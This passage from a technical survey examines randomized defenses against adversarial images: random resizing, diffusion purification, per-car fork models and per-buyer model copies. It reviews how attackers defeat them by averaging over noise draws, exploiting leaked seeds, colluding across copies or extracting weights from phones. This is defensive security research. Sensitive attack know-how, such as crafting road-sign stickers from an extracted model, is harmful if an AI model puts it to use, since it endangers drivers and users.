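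This example can't show any benefit from hiding the draw, because the attacker's best move is to push the input towards the other class, whatever the noise. With real images, the model's weaknesses can vary more from draw to draw. Even so, experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. When Gao and colleagues retrained a model to handle up to six of BaRT's transformations, its accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

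They suggest randomizing over parts of a task whose weaknesses don't overlap. A speech recognizer, for example, might pick at random which frequency bands to use. An attacker would have to fool the model in all the bands, and a change that works in one might be useless in another. The matching penny gap is large when the weaknesses don't overlap, but resizing an image by a few pixels doesn't come close to meeting this condition.

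### First attack with the randomness fixed

When an attack on a randomized model fails, the defense may be strong or the attack may be faulty. To help tell which, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the tester draw one set of random numbers, keep it fixed, and attack the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the tester should probably fix the attack. If it succeeds, the tester gradually turns the randomness back on and checks that the success rate starts to fall.

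The single-pattern attack of Xie and colleagues left only 1.1% accuracy on the fixed pattern, so it passes the first part of this check, and the check alone would not have exposed their mistake. The clue was that the ensemble-pattern attack left 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for but 62.9% on new draws. A difference that large can mean that no image fools the model on most patterns, or that the attacker prepared for too few, and the way to find out is to prepare for more.

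The success rate with fixed randomness also indicates how well the defense would hold up against an own-device attacker who fixes the seed.

### Noise that slows the attacker down

Not every study found randomness worthless against an attacker who has the weights. Sharad and colleagues compared their noise-adding defense with two other randomized defenses. They tested theirs against a white-box attacker and a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the network but not the defense.

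Noise often helped against the gray-box attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, noise raised the average accuracy of a version of the defense that reduces the number of colors from 20.55% to 49.19% under eleven attacks. Accuracy on untouched images fell from 94.55% to 85.03%. In some other combinations, noise did not help. On handwritten digits, for instance, average accuracy under attack fell from 62.70% to 60.98%.

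But an attacker who extracts a model from an app is rarely a gray-box attacker, because the app also contains the code that prepares images for the model. The gray-box setting better fits an attack on a company that runs a well-known public network on its server, behind secret preprocessing. Even there, Gao and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to work out the preprocessing from the server's answers.

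All three defenses failed against the white-box attacker, but the noise slowed the attack. Without noise, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to make the model 80% confident in the chosen label, on average. With the stronger of two noise levels, Sharad and colleagues' defense kept that confidence below 5% after 20 steps, and the attacker needed about 140 steps to reach 60%. The image distortion needed for a confident wrong answer also rose, from below 0.02 to above 0.035 on their scale.

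Sharad and colleagues conclude that noise may be good enough when the attacker has little time or can make only small changes. The time limit seems unlikely to matter after a leak, because an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare a picture overnight. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense gains nothing by merely making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Time could matter if the attacker had to respond to live video, for example. The limit on distortion matters more. The noise could prevent an attack that would otherwise have worked if people would notice the larger change needed to overcome it, or if a later processing step would remove that change.

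### One picture and many phones

The studies above report how often a model resists an attack on average. A company with a million phones also needs to know how many of them a single picture could fool. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) designed a measure for this in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They call each copy of a model on a device an "installation" and give each its own seed. All installations share the same original weights, unlike the products in a later section, which each carry a different model.

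Their attacker can read the weights and the architecture and can change the input at any stage before it reaches the model. The attacker can't touch the training, the outputs or, "most importantly", the seeds. This describes a remote attacker who has extracted the weights, not one who runs the model on their own device.

The measure R(d, q, n) is the fraction of adversarial inputs that fool at least q · n installations, with q · n rounded down to a whole number. Here d is the defense, n is the number of installations and q is a share between 0 and 1. Lower values are better for the defender.

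In an example with n = 128 installations, five inputs fool 128, 125, 90, 60 and 3 of them. For q = 0.5, an input must fool at least 64 installations, which three of the five do, so R = 60%. For q = 0.95, the threshold is 121, which two inputs meet, so R = 40%. For q = 1, an input must fool all 128, which only the first does, so R = 20%. If the model were deterministic, each input would fool either all installations or none, so R would be the same for every q.

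R contains information that is lost in an average. Suppose adversarial inputs fool 50% of installations on average. Each input might fool half of the installations, or half of the inputs might fool every installation and the rest fool none. The second case is much worse for the company, because an attacker with the weights can test the inputs on simulated seeds and send only those that work everywhere.

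Potdevin and colleagues applied the measure to VGG19, an image classifier, using 35,104 photographs it had labelled correctly. They made adversarial versions with six standard attacks and ran them on 128 installations. The defenses added noise to the image, the weights or both, or combined the answers of several noisy copies of the network. The noise was weak enough for the model to keep 98% or 99% of its accuracy on ordinary images.

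The share of inputs that fooled most or all installations clearly fell as the number of installations grew. The simplest method, adding noise only to the image, did best overall, which surprised Potdevin and colleagues. But the share did not always fall to zero, and they expect that some adversarial images are largely unaffected by the noise. One older attack, L-BFGS, did considerably better than the other five.

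Part of this decline is arithmetic. An input that fools 99% of all possible installations will fool 128 out of 128 only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28), so R for q = 1 can fall sharply as n grows even if the inputs still fool nearly every phone. The values for q = 0.5 or 0.8 are a better measure of the damage an attacker could do, and the results at q = 0.5 were less reassuring.

The more serious problem is that all six attacks targeted the original VGG19 without any noise, using the default settings of a public software package. The attacks did not account for the defense, even though the attacker in the threat model has access to the weights. They correspond to the vanilla attack of Xie and colleagues, in which the iterative attack left the defense with 96.9% accuracy. An attack that used averaging later reduced that defense's accuracy to zero. Some of the six attacks, such as DeepFool,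 also look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The resulting images lie just across the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push them back.

The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who averages over simulated seeds. The measure would work well for evaluating such an attacker, since one could prepare each image on one set of seeds and count how many installations with new seeds it fools. Athalye and colleagues ran a similar experiment. If each new draw is treated as an installation, their ten-out-of-ten rule amounts to q = 1 and n = 10, and R was 100% for random resizing and padding.

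Even a low R may not protect a company whose attackers can choose among many pictures. If one input in a thousand fooled every installation, about 35 of the 35,104 in this test would do so. A spammer who can use any photograph would test them all on the extracted model and send one of those 35, though an attacker who needs a particular photograph to get through would probably fail.

Since this work, averaging has become a routine part of testing randomized defenses, but it doesn't always help the attacker as much as knowing the draw would. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that against diffusion purification, which uses far more random numbers than resizing, even an averaged gradient differs considerably from the one the attacker would compute if they knew the noise.

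## Diffusion purification: how much robustness is lost when the attacker knows the noise

Unlike random resizing, diffusion purification seems to hinder an attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know the random noise used in a given run. Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Other researchers have since attacked the same model with and without knowledge of the noise to measure how much hiding it adds to robustness.

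### Adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images. Image generators start from pure noise and use such a model to remove a little at a time until a picture appears. The defense of Nie and colleagues, DiffPure, uses one to clean a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. It first mixes the picture with Gaussian noise:

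x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · e.

Here x_0 is the submitted picture, e is the noise, with a separate random number for each pixel value, and a sets how much of the picture remains. In the usual setting for small photographs, a is about 0.9, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 40 steps on the 255-step scale, five times the attacker's usual limit of 8. More noise would hide the attacker's changes better, but it would also destroy the features the classifier needs.

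The diffusion model then removes the noise in up to 100 small steps, commonly using either DDPM or DDIM. Each DDPM step subtracts some of the noise the model detects and adds a smaller amount of new noise. DDIM adds no new noise, so the same noisy picture always leads to the same cleaned one. DDPM therefore draws random numbers in both phases and DDIM only in the first. For a 32 × 32 pixel color picture, DDPM with 100 steps draws roughly 300,000 random numbers and DDIM draws 3,072.

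The classifier behind the purifier is unprotected. The one used by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* labelled 95.12% of test pictures correctly without an attack and 0.00% under attack. An attacker who runs the model on their own device can delete the purifier and attack the classifier directly.

### Early tests overstated the protection

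An attacker needs gradients through the whole purifier, which means tracing the effect of each pixel through dozens of runs of a large network. Storing the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, meaning that the model still labeled that share of test pictures correctly under attack.

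The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its numerical errors weaken the attack. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead approximated the purifier with fewer, larger steps so they could compute gradients by ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from this approximation.

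In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) saved enough memory to use the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results when needed. Their attack took 200 steps, averaged 20 noise draws at each step, and reduced the model's accuracy from about 90% to 45.83%. Accuracy was 45.64% with twice as many draws and 46.16% with twice as many steps, so neither change made a real difference.

These attackers knew the weights but not the noise, and they couldn't get the model's accuracy much below 46%.

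### Giving the attacker the noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether the hidden noise was responsible by giving the attacker some or all of it, a known-noise attack that they call the "deterministic white-box" setting. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel value, at four levels of knowledge. The DDPM version gave these results:

| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Robust accuracy |
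|---|---|
| None of the noise (averages over 10 draws) | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during removal | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

A later paper, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cites the last result as 16.8%, which matches the original.

Hiding all the noise from the attacker gained the defender about 30 percentage points. This estimates the matching penny gap, which was close to zero for random resizing. Learning only the starting noise gained the attacker 2 points and learning only the removal noise gained 12, so each phase still protects the model when the other phase's noise has leaked. But software usually computes both from one seed, so an attacker who has the seed can reproduce all the noise.

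The DDIM version kept 42.19% against the averaging attack. Its second phase adds no noise, so an attacker who knows the starting noise knows all the randomness. Liu and colleagues found that the DDIM version lost almost all of its robustness against such an attacker.

The 30-point difference is approximate, because both figures depend on how strong the attack is. When Liu and colleagues increased the averaging attack from 20 steps and 10 draws to 200 steps and 20 draws, DDPM's robust accuracy fell to 41.02%. A longer known-noise attack might also have lowered the 16.80%.

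*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, by Yuezhang and Wei, independently found a similar drop. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for DDPM fell from 59.3% under an averaging attack to 23.7% when they used the same noise for the attack and the test. For DDIM with known noise, it was 10.9%. On 200 pictures from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, robust accuracy fell from 59.0% to 29.5%, although they could compute only approximate gradients there.

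Purification still provides some robustness when the attacker knows the noise. Yuezhang and Wei attribute this to purification shrinking small differences between images. With the noise fixed, a small random change to the input was 23% as large after DDPM purification and 28% as large after DDIM, which is consistent with DDIM's lower accuracy.

A designer can strengthen this part of the defense, which doesn't depend on a secret, by training the diffusion model further on adversarially altered images. When Liu and colleagues did this, DDPM's robust accuracy rose from 47.27% to 51.46% under the averaging attack. It also rose when the attacker knew the noise.

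### Why averaging misses the best direction

Averaging over draws works when they share weaknesses, as they did with random resizing. But in diffusion purification, Yuezhang and Wei found that the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned picture as attack-sized changes to the input did. Each draw is almost a different model, with its own most effective direction of attack.

They compared attacks prepared for different draws. The average similarity was 0.08, on a scale where 1 means two attacks change the picture in exactly the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. An attack that averaged over 15 draws had a similarity of 0.17 to the best attack they found for the draw the model actually used.

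A simplified calculation shows why more draws don't solve the problem. Suppose the best directions for any two draws have similarity c. The average of n such directions then has a similarity to the best direction for a new draw of

c / √(c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.08, this gives 0.21 for 15 draws, a little above the measured value. As n grows, the result approaches √c, or about 0.28. Averaging removes the attacker's sampling error, but the victim's model still uses one particular draw, and the best attack direction for that draw is mostly unrelated to the average. This may be why Li and colleagues gained nothing by increasing the number of draws from 20 to 40.

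Yuezhang and Wei propose that a change fools the model under a given draw if it moves the picture far enough in that draw's most effective direction. At a similarity of 0.17, only 17% of the length of the attacker's change lies in that direction. They tested the idea on a classifier without noise by gradually turning random changes towards the adversarial direction. Accuracy usually dropped sharply at some point, consistent with this proposal, though less abruptly than it would if the boundary between labels were perfectly straight.

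### The fixed-seed experiments that found little loss

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues had come to a very different conclusion, that the robustness of all three randomized defenses they tested came from something other than randomness. They attacked each defense with fresh noise and with a fixed seed. The fixed-seed attack was also a known-noise attack, because it used the same noise as the test.

One of the three was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the fixed and random versions were equally robust. A vote over many copies comes out nearly the same whichever noise the program draws, so hiding the noise gains little. This is consistent with the purification results, because DiffPure normally cleans and classifies a picture only once and its answer depends on a single draw.

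The second defense adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture to look more like the training data. The two versions were almost equally robust even with a single noisy copy, so voting can't explain why the difference was so small. The noise may have had little effect on the model's weaknesses, or the attack may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

The third, DiffPure, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% with fresh noise. With three seeds, it matched the fresh-noise version. Lucas and colleagues pointed out that 67% is about three quarters of 88%, and credited most of the robustness to denoising.

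| Test | Fresh noise | Known noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 67% | 21 |
| Liu and colleagues, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 47.27% | 16.80% | 30 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 23.7% | 36 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, ImageNet | 59.0% | 29.5% | 30 |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Fixing the noise lowered robustness by at least 21 points in every test. The main disagreement is about how much robustness remained, and Lucas and colleagues probably used an attack too weak to measure that.

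Their 88% is suspiciously high. Other researchers found that DiffPure labels about 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with no attack, so the attack on the fresh-noise version seems to have fooled it on very few. The original test cut accuracy to 70.64%, even with its weak gradients. If an attack barely works while the noise is hidden and starts to work once the noise is fixed, the noise was helping the defender, at least against that attack.

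The weakness has several possible causes. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, and Lee and Kim later found that its adjoint gradients were poor. Their attack, A-PGD, came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, while a simpler attack with averaging left it with 46.84%. Liu and colleagues also found that AutoAttack's version for randomized models had a bug that made it accept a picture as adversarial if the picture fooled the model once, even by luck. Fixing the bug lowered the measured accuracy by up to 10 points. Lucas and colleagues don't state how far they let the attack change each pixel, and a tight limit would raise all three of their figures.

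It is also unclear which noise Lucas and colleagues fixed. They describe the removal phase as deterministic and say they reset the seed for the noise added at the start. But Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to draw new noise during removal too. If Lucas and colleagues fixed only the starting noise, their test corresponds to the second row of Liu and colleagues' table, where DDPM lost just 2 points. If the program took all its random numbers from the generator they reset, they fixed all the noise, and their test corresponds to the last row.

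The later experiments give a better estimate of how much robustness DiffPure would lose if the seed leaked, because they used stronger gradients and controlled the noise in both phases. The finding on randomized smoothing still holds, and it applies to defenses that combine many noisy copies.

### Attacks that succeed without the noise

Hidden noise may protect less than the 30-point gap suggests. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found and corrected errors in earlier programs for computing exact gradients through a purifier, and averaged over as many as 128 noise draws at once. They argue that an attack with correct gradients can steer the diffusion model into producing a misleading picture, so it doesn't need to get its changes past the model.

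In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) attributed more of the attacker's difficulty to averaging itself and designed an attack that concentrates on the most vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues found that this kind of refinement made attacks less effective once the gradients were correct. Researchers still disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the noise and how much from faulty gradients.

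Kassis and colleagues also tested several purifications of each picture, to account for an attacker who can resubmit it. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%, even though the attacker never learned the noise. This is close to the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knew the noise. Keeping the noise secret may therefore help the defender very little if a system allows repeated attempts.

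Measured robustness also depends on the limit on pixel changes. Kassis and colleagues replaced that limit with a measure of how similar two pictures look, and made smooth changes that affect many neighboring pixels together. Purification removes these less easily than scattered changes, and accuracy fell to about 0%. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, confirms that this attack leaves two standard purifiers with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though the new one held up much better. Someone sending a picture past a phone's filter has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 steps, as long as the picture still looks right to the recipient.

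### Who can know the noise

A device's owner can usually delete the purifier or overwrite the model's output, so knowing the noise helps only an owner who can read the program's memory but can't change the program.

A remote attacker benefits only if they can predict the victim's noise before sending the picture. Liu and colleagues call their setting realistic if the attacker knows the generator's seed or starting state, which could happen if the seed is a default or is taken from a clock.

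Code written for experiments could create the same weakness. To make their noise repeatable, Yuezhang and Wei computed every seed from a base seed, the picture-batch number and the step number, using a formula they published. This is good practice in research, but if a developer left such code in a product, anyone who extracted the program could read the formula and perhaps the base seed. They would then only need to work out how many pictures the victim's device had already processed.

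An attacker gains less from narrowing down the seed than from knowing it. Liu and colleagues gave an attacker 128 possible sets of noise and had it average over all of them in a single-step attack. This raised the model's error much less than when the attacker knew the exact noise. However, an attacker who can send many pictures could prepare one for each candidate seed.

The averaging attack's computing time is unlikely to deter attackers. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,024 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels in about seven days on eight graphics cards, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. That is about 1.3 hours per picture on one card.

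The computation the defense needs is a bigger obstacle on a phone, which would have to run the diffusion model for every picture. Li and colleagues report that DDIM can remove the noise in a single step and still get 91.80% of pictures right without an attack and 41.41% under one. DDPM got only 68.75% right without an attack when they cut it to five steps. A phone would therefore probably use DDIM, which draws noise only once per picture and loses nearly all its robustness if an attacker can predict that draw.

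## Cars and products that each carry a different model

A designer can also use random numbers to make the model itself, so that each device runs a slightly different one. This randomness is per-device because each device keeps its model for days or months. Unlike these devices, the "installations" of Potdevin and colleagues share the same weights and differ only in their seeds.

In the usual example, an attacker buys a car, copies the road-sign model out of its computer, and designs a sticker that makes the model misread a stop sign. The sticker should fool every car of that type if they all have the same model, but it may not fool the others if each car has a different one.

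### A car that makes its own models

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each car make new models after it leaves the factory. Their method, fMTD (short for "fork moving target defense"), has five steps:

1. The car copies the factory model and adds a random number to every weight. For a block of weights M, the number lies between w · min(M) and w · max(M), where w sets the strength of the change.
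2. The car retrains the altered copy on the factory's training pictures until its accuracy stops improving. The result is a "fork model".
3. The car repeats this with new random numbers until it has several fork models, usually 20.
4. When the camera sees a sign, all the fork models classify it. If too few of them agree, the car flags the sign as a possible attack.
5. The car acts on the most common answer or, in a version with a human present, asks the human to read any flagged sign.

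For example, if w is 0.2 and the weights in a block range from −0.5 to 0.4, each weight changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.08.

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory model and the training pictures, and knows the whole procedure and the distribution of the random numbers, but not their values. This is the committed attacker of the first section, except that the unknown draw r is now a set of models. Song and colleagues leave out attackers who break into the victim's own car, who could do more damage by other means. They call the fork models a "quasi-secret" because an attacker who has the factory model already knows a good deal about them.

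Making 20 fork models for road signs took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer board for running neural networks. Retraining the factory model took 11 to 18 passes through the training pictures, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. An electric car could do this retraining while it charges overnight, but a real car's model would probably take much longer, because these networks were small and the pictures only 32 × 32 pixels.

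### How often an attack carries over to a new model

Song and colleagues measured transfer by attacking the factory model with the Carlini–Wagner method and trying the altered pictures on one new model of the same design. Every picture fooled the factory model. On the new model, the success rate was 6.72% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 17.3% for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 7.17% for German road signs (GTSRB).

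When a picture fooled a new model, the model often gave a different wrong answer from the one the attacker wanted. Wrong answers therefore tend to vary between models, which makes disagreement a useful sign of an attack. The car flagged around 50% of attacks with three fork models and about 90% with 20. On road signs with w = 0.3, more than three fork models were enough to flag every attack. Even without a human, the most common answer was correct for 98% of the attacked pictures on CIFAR-10, and on road signs once w was raised to 0.5.

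The alarm also goes off when there is no attack. The most sensitive setting triggers the alarm when even one model gives a different answer from the rest, and it flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On road signs, Song and colleagues found a setting that stopped nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate of 4%. The driver would have to read one in every 25 ordinary signs for the car, and Song and colleagues assume the driver never makes a mistake.

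The low transfer rates probably make the defense look better than it is. Song and colleagues seem to have measured them on models trained from scratch, before they introduced the shortcut of retraining an altered copy. Their later results show that attacks transfer better to fork models. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) describe another defense that alters and retrains copies of one base model, and they say that transfer between such copies is usually high. They try to reduce it by retraining each copy on differently transformed pictures.

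The other reason is that the attack made the smallest change it could. The Carlini–Wagner method has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong answer's score must lead. Song and colleagues mostly used κ = 0, so the attack stopped as soon as the wrong answer took the lead. Another model with a slightly different decision boundary can easily classify such a picture correctly. In their CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded more often on a new model as the changes grew larger. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), which proposed choosing at random from a pool of sibling models, also found that the protection depends on limiting how much the attacker can change the picture.

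The averages also combine pictures that differ widely in how often they fool new models. All 20 new models were right about nearly half of the altered pictures, so every success came from the rest. If each picture had the same chance of fooling each model, independently of the others, then at the measured rates all 20 would have been right about only roughly 17% of the pictures. An attacker could train a few test models at home and keep only the pictures that fool most of them.

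### An attacker who makes fork models too

Nothing in the threat model stops an attacker from following the same procedure as the car. The 2019 experiments didn't include such an attacker, but the same researchers tested one two years later. Song, Yan and Tan (2021), in *DeepMTD*, had the attacker make 20 fork models and look for one small change that fooled them together. The attack minimizes

D(x, x′) + c · Σ L_k(x′),

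where D is the size of the change, L_k measures how far model k is from giving the wrong answer, and c balances the two. This is an averaging attack in which each random draw is a whole model.

| Attack | Tested on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the factory model | A new model | 6.72% | 17.3% | 7.17% |
| On 20 self-made models | A new model | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| On 20 self-made models | The same 20 models | 50.25% | 57.15% | 52% |

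Imitating the procedure made the attack three to seven times as successful on a model the attacker had never seen. The last two rows suggest that keeping the fork models secret gave little protection. On road signs, the attack succeeded almost as often on an unknown model (51%) as on the attacker's own (52%). Copying all 20 models out of the victim's car would hardly have improved this attack.

This attack was weak, and a better one might have succeeded. It failed about half the time against models the attacker already had, although the same method always fooled a single known model. By the fixed-randomness check of Carlini and colleagues, an attack that fails this often on known models needs more work. The attack seems to have accepted inputs that fooled only a bare majority of the attacker's models. In three examples that Song and colleagues show, between 55% and 65% of those models gave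 the wrong answer.

The attack was easier to detect because it was weak, and models disagree when a change fools only half of them. With 20 fork models, w = 0.3 and the most sensitive alarm, the car flagged 94 of 100 altered road signs and misread five of the other six. When Song and colleagues made the alarm less sensitive, so that it flagged only about 2% of ordinary signs, the share of attacks that failed dropped to 72%. That share had been 98.9% against the simpler attack on the factory model.

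Training the car's models from scratch raised the figure to 99%, with 4% false alarms. Song and colleagues don't say whether the attacker in their test also trained models from scratch. An attacker who knew about the change would, so the 99% is too optimistic if theirs didn't.

All these defense rates hold only if a human correctly reads every flagged sign. Song and colleagues give no rate for a car that has to decide alone against this attacker. With about half of the car's models fooled, the majority vote could be right or wrong.

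A shortcut that saves computing time might also weaken the alarm. To avoid running all 20 models on every sign, the car can pick three at random and stop if they agree. This cut the running time by a factor of up to five and cost only 2.2 points of protection against the simpler attack. But suppose a sticker makes ten of the 20 models give the same wrong answer. With all 20 running, the car would always notice the disagreement. Three randomly chosen models would all be wrong with probability

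(10 · 9 · 8) / (20 · 19 · 18) ≈ 10.5%,

and the car would then accept the wrong answer without an alarm. If it picked three new models for each video frame, the sticker would get several chances.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Two models can have completely different weights and still make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same pictures. In another test, Song and colleagues gave the attacker only the training pictures. The attacker trained a substitute model and computed a "universal" change, which is a single pattern that can be added to any picture. It fooled the model it was made on 38% of the time and a new model 37% of the time. Using the fork models and a human reader together reduced the success rate to 5%, but raised false alarms on 11% of ordinary signs.

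*Ares* (2022), a framework for playing attacks against defenses over many rounds, gives similar evidence about defenses that switch between models. Attacks still transferred when each gradient came from a different one of the defender's models. The suggested explanation is that the models' gradients point in similar directions, so each step of the attack builds on the last. If so, the defender needs models with different weaknesses, which drawing different random numbers doesn't guarantee. A training method that makes the models' gradients less similar might help.

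### One sticker and many cars

An attacker's sticker stays on the sign as cars drive past. Each car has its own models, so the attacker gets a new chance with every car, like the persistent attacker who resubmits a picture. But the attacker who uses a sticker doesn't need to see the results or be there.

How much the defense helps therefore depends on the attacker's goal. It could greatly reduce the number of accidents from a sticker that would otherwise fool every car. It also helps a particular driver, whose car will probably read the sign correctly. It does much less to stop someone who wants to cause one accident and doesn't care which car is involved.

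Song and colleagues altered stored pictures, so their experiments don't show how a real sticker would perform. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, which makes the attack harder whether or not the cars have different models.

Song and colleagues recommend a secure pseudo-random generator for the cars' random draws, but each car also needs its own seed. If the cars shared a default seed, an attacker who bought one could learn the models in all of them.

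### Copies made by the seller

A seller can instead make a different copy of the model for each customer before delivery. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a malicious buyer who finds adversarial examples on their own copy and then tries them on another buyer's. The paper calls this a replication attack. The replication rate is the share of pictures that fool the attacker's copy and also fool the victim's.

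Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less than the one in the fMTD studies. Buyers can submit pictures to their own copy up to about a million times, but they see only the label it returns. They can't read the model's weights and don't have the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing these limits by running the model on the seller's server or inside protected hardware.

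The simplest way to make different copies is to train each one from scratch with a different seed, but this took about 3,800 seconds per copy on a data-center graphics card. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two ways to make a new copy from one trained model without further training. They call both "parameter rewriting", although neither needs to change the original network's weights.

In one method, the copy computes the original model's score for each class and adds α times the score of a randomly chosen partner class. Suppose α is 0.8 and the original model gives a stop sign scores of 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.04 for "speed limit". In copy A, the partner of "stop" is "yield", that of "yield" is "speed limit", and that of "speed limit" is "stop". The new scores are 0.948 for "stop", 0.092 for "yield" and 0.76 for "speed limit", so the copy still correctly answers "stop".

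Now the attacker alters the picture until the original scores are 0.75 for "stop", 0 for "yield" and 0.25 for "speed limit". Copy A gives "speed limit" 0.25 + 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.85 and "stop" 0.75, so it misreads the sign. In copy B, "stop" is the partner of "yield" and "speed limit" is the partner of "stop", so it gives "stop" 0.95 and "yield" 0.60 and reads the sign correctly.

The other method adds "attractors". For each class, the seller uses a secret seed to generate several random patterns. The copy compares the picture with these patterns and adds a small score that rises and falls steeply as the picture changes. An attack that searches for the easiest way to change the label tends to follow these steep changes in the score. Another copy has different patterns, so the same change to the picture usually fails to fool it.

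The table gives replication rates for HopSkipJump and GeoDA, two attacks that need only the model's labels. The attractor rows are for the stronger of two versions Zhang and colleagues built.

| How the seller makes the copies | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | Road signs, HopSkipJump | Road signs, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Mixed scores | 34.0% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
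| Attractors | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Separate training and mixed scores | 4.5% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Separate training and attractors | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

In their summary, Zhang and colleagues highlight the road-sign result for HopSkipJump, giving 0.5% with attractors and 6.5% with separate training, but their detailed results give 7.0% for separate training. This comparison is one of the most favorable to attractors. Under GeoDA, attractors did slightly worse on road signs than separate training. Mixing the scores did worse than separate training in three of the four columns, though it takes almost no extra work.

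Attractors lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on road signs. They did little to protect the attacker's own copy, which HopSkipJump fooled more than 96% of the time on both sets. A buyer who only wants to fool their own product can therefore do so without reading the weights.

### Buyers who pool their copies

A group of buyers, or one person buying under several names, can compare copies. Zhang and colleagues tested a collusion attack in which the attackers average the outputs of several copies, search for pictures that fool the average, and keep only those that also fool every copy they hold. Averaging cancels much of the effect of the attractors the seller added, because they differ from copy to copy while the rest of the model has much in common.

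The success rate on a new victim rose steadily with the number of copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) say in a follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors*, that the rate would eventually reach 100%. They also found that it rose because the attacks came to depend less on the attractors and more on the original model's own weaknesses. With one copy, most successful attacks worked mainly by changing the attractors' scores, but with eight, the attractors' influence had begun to shrink.

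The copy varies the attractors' weight from picture to picture, based on the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities. It gives the attractors a lot of weight when the gap is very small or very large, and almost none in between. An attack has to pass through all three ranges as it pushes a picture from a confident right answer to a wrong one. The attractors should mislead it at the start and the end, and the changing weight may keep it going in circles.

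With this change, the success rate of the averaging collusion attack on CIFAR-10 leveled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 95.1%, slightly better than with fixed attractors. Zhang and colleagues also adapted a second attack, which moves along the decision boundary while keeping the picture adversarial for every colluder. They could use it with at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on road signs. Its success rate rose more slowly than before, but they couldn't tell whether it was leveling off.

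The adaptive version also made the attacker's own copy harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's success rate against that copy fell from 97.5% with the fixed version to 44.3%. Part of the drop may come from the test. Zhang and colleagues limited how much the attack could change an image this time, but they report the same figures for the fixed version as in the earlier study, which mentions no such limit.

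A defense that works by misdirecting the search for adversarial examples should also raise suspicion. Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses that misdirected this search without removing the examples. Each copy still contains the original network, and the method does not make that network more robust.

### When buyers can read their own copy

The scheme assumes that buyers can't read their models' weights. Protected hardware may prevent this in some products, but the SafetyCore case and the surveys of Android apps show that ordinary phones often don't. Zhang and colleagues partly drop that assumption in their collusion test, where the attackers know every parameter of the copies they hold but still attack each copy as a whole. Neither study tests a buyer who removes what the seller added, so what follows is inference.

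Removing the attractors looks easy because they are a separate component, with about 2 kilobytes of data added to a network of about 78,000 kilobytes. A buyer who removes them has the original model. If the seller made all the copies by rewriting one model, every other buyer has the same original, and the attacker can compute its gradients exactly.

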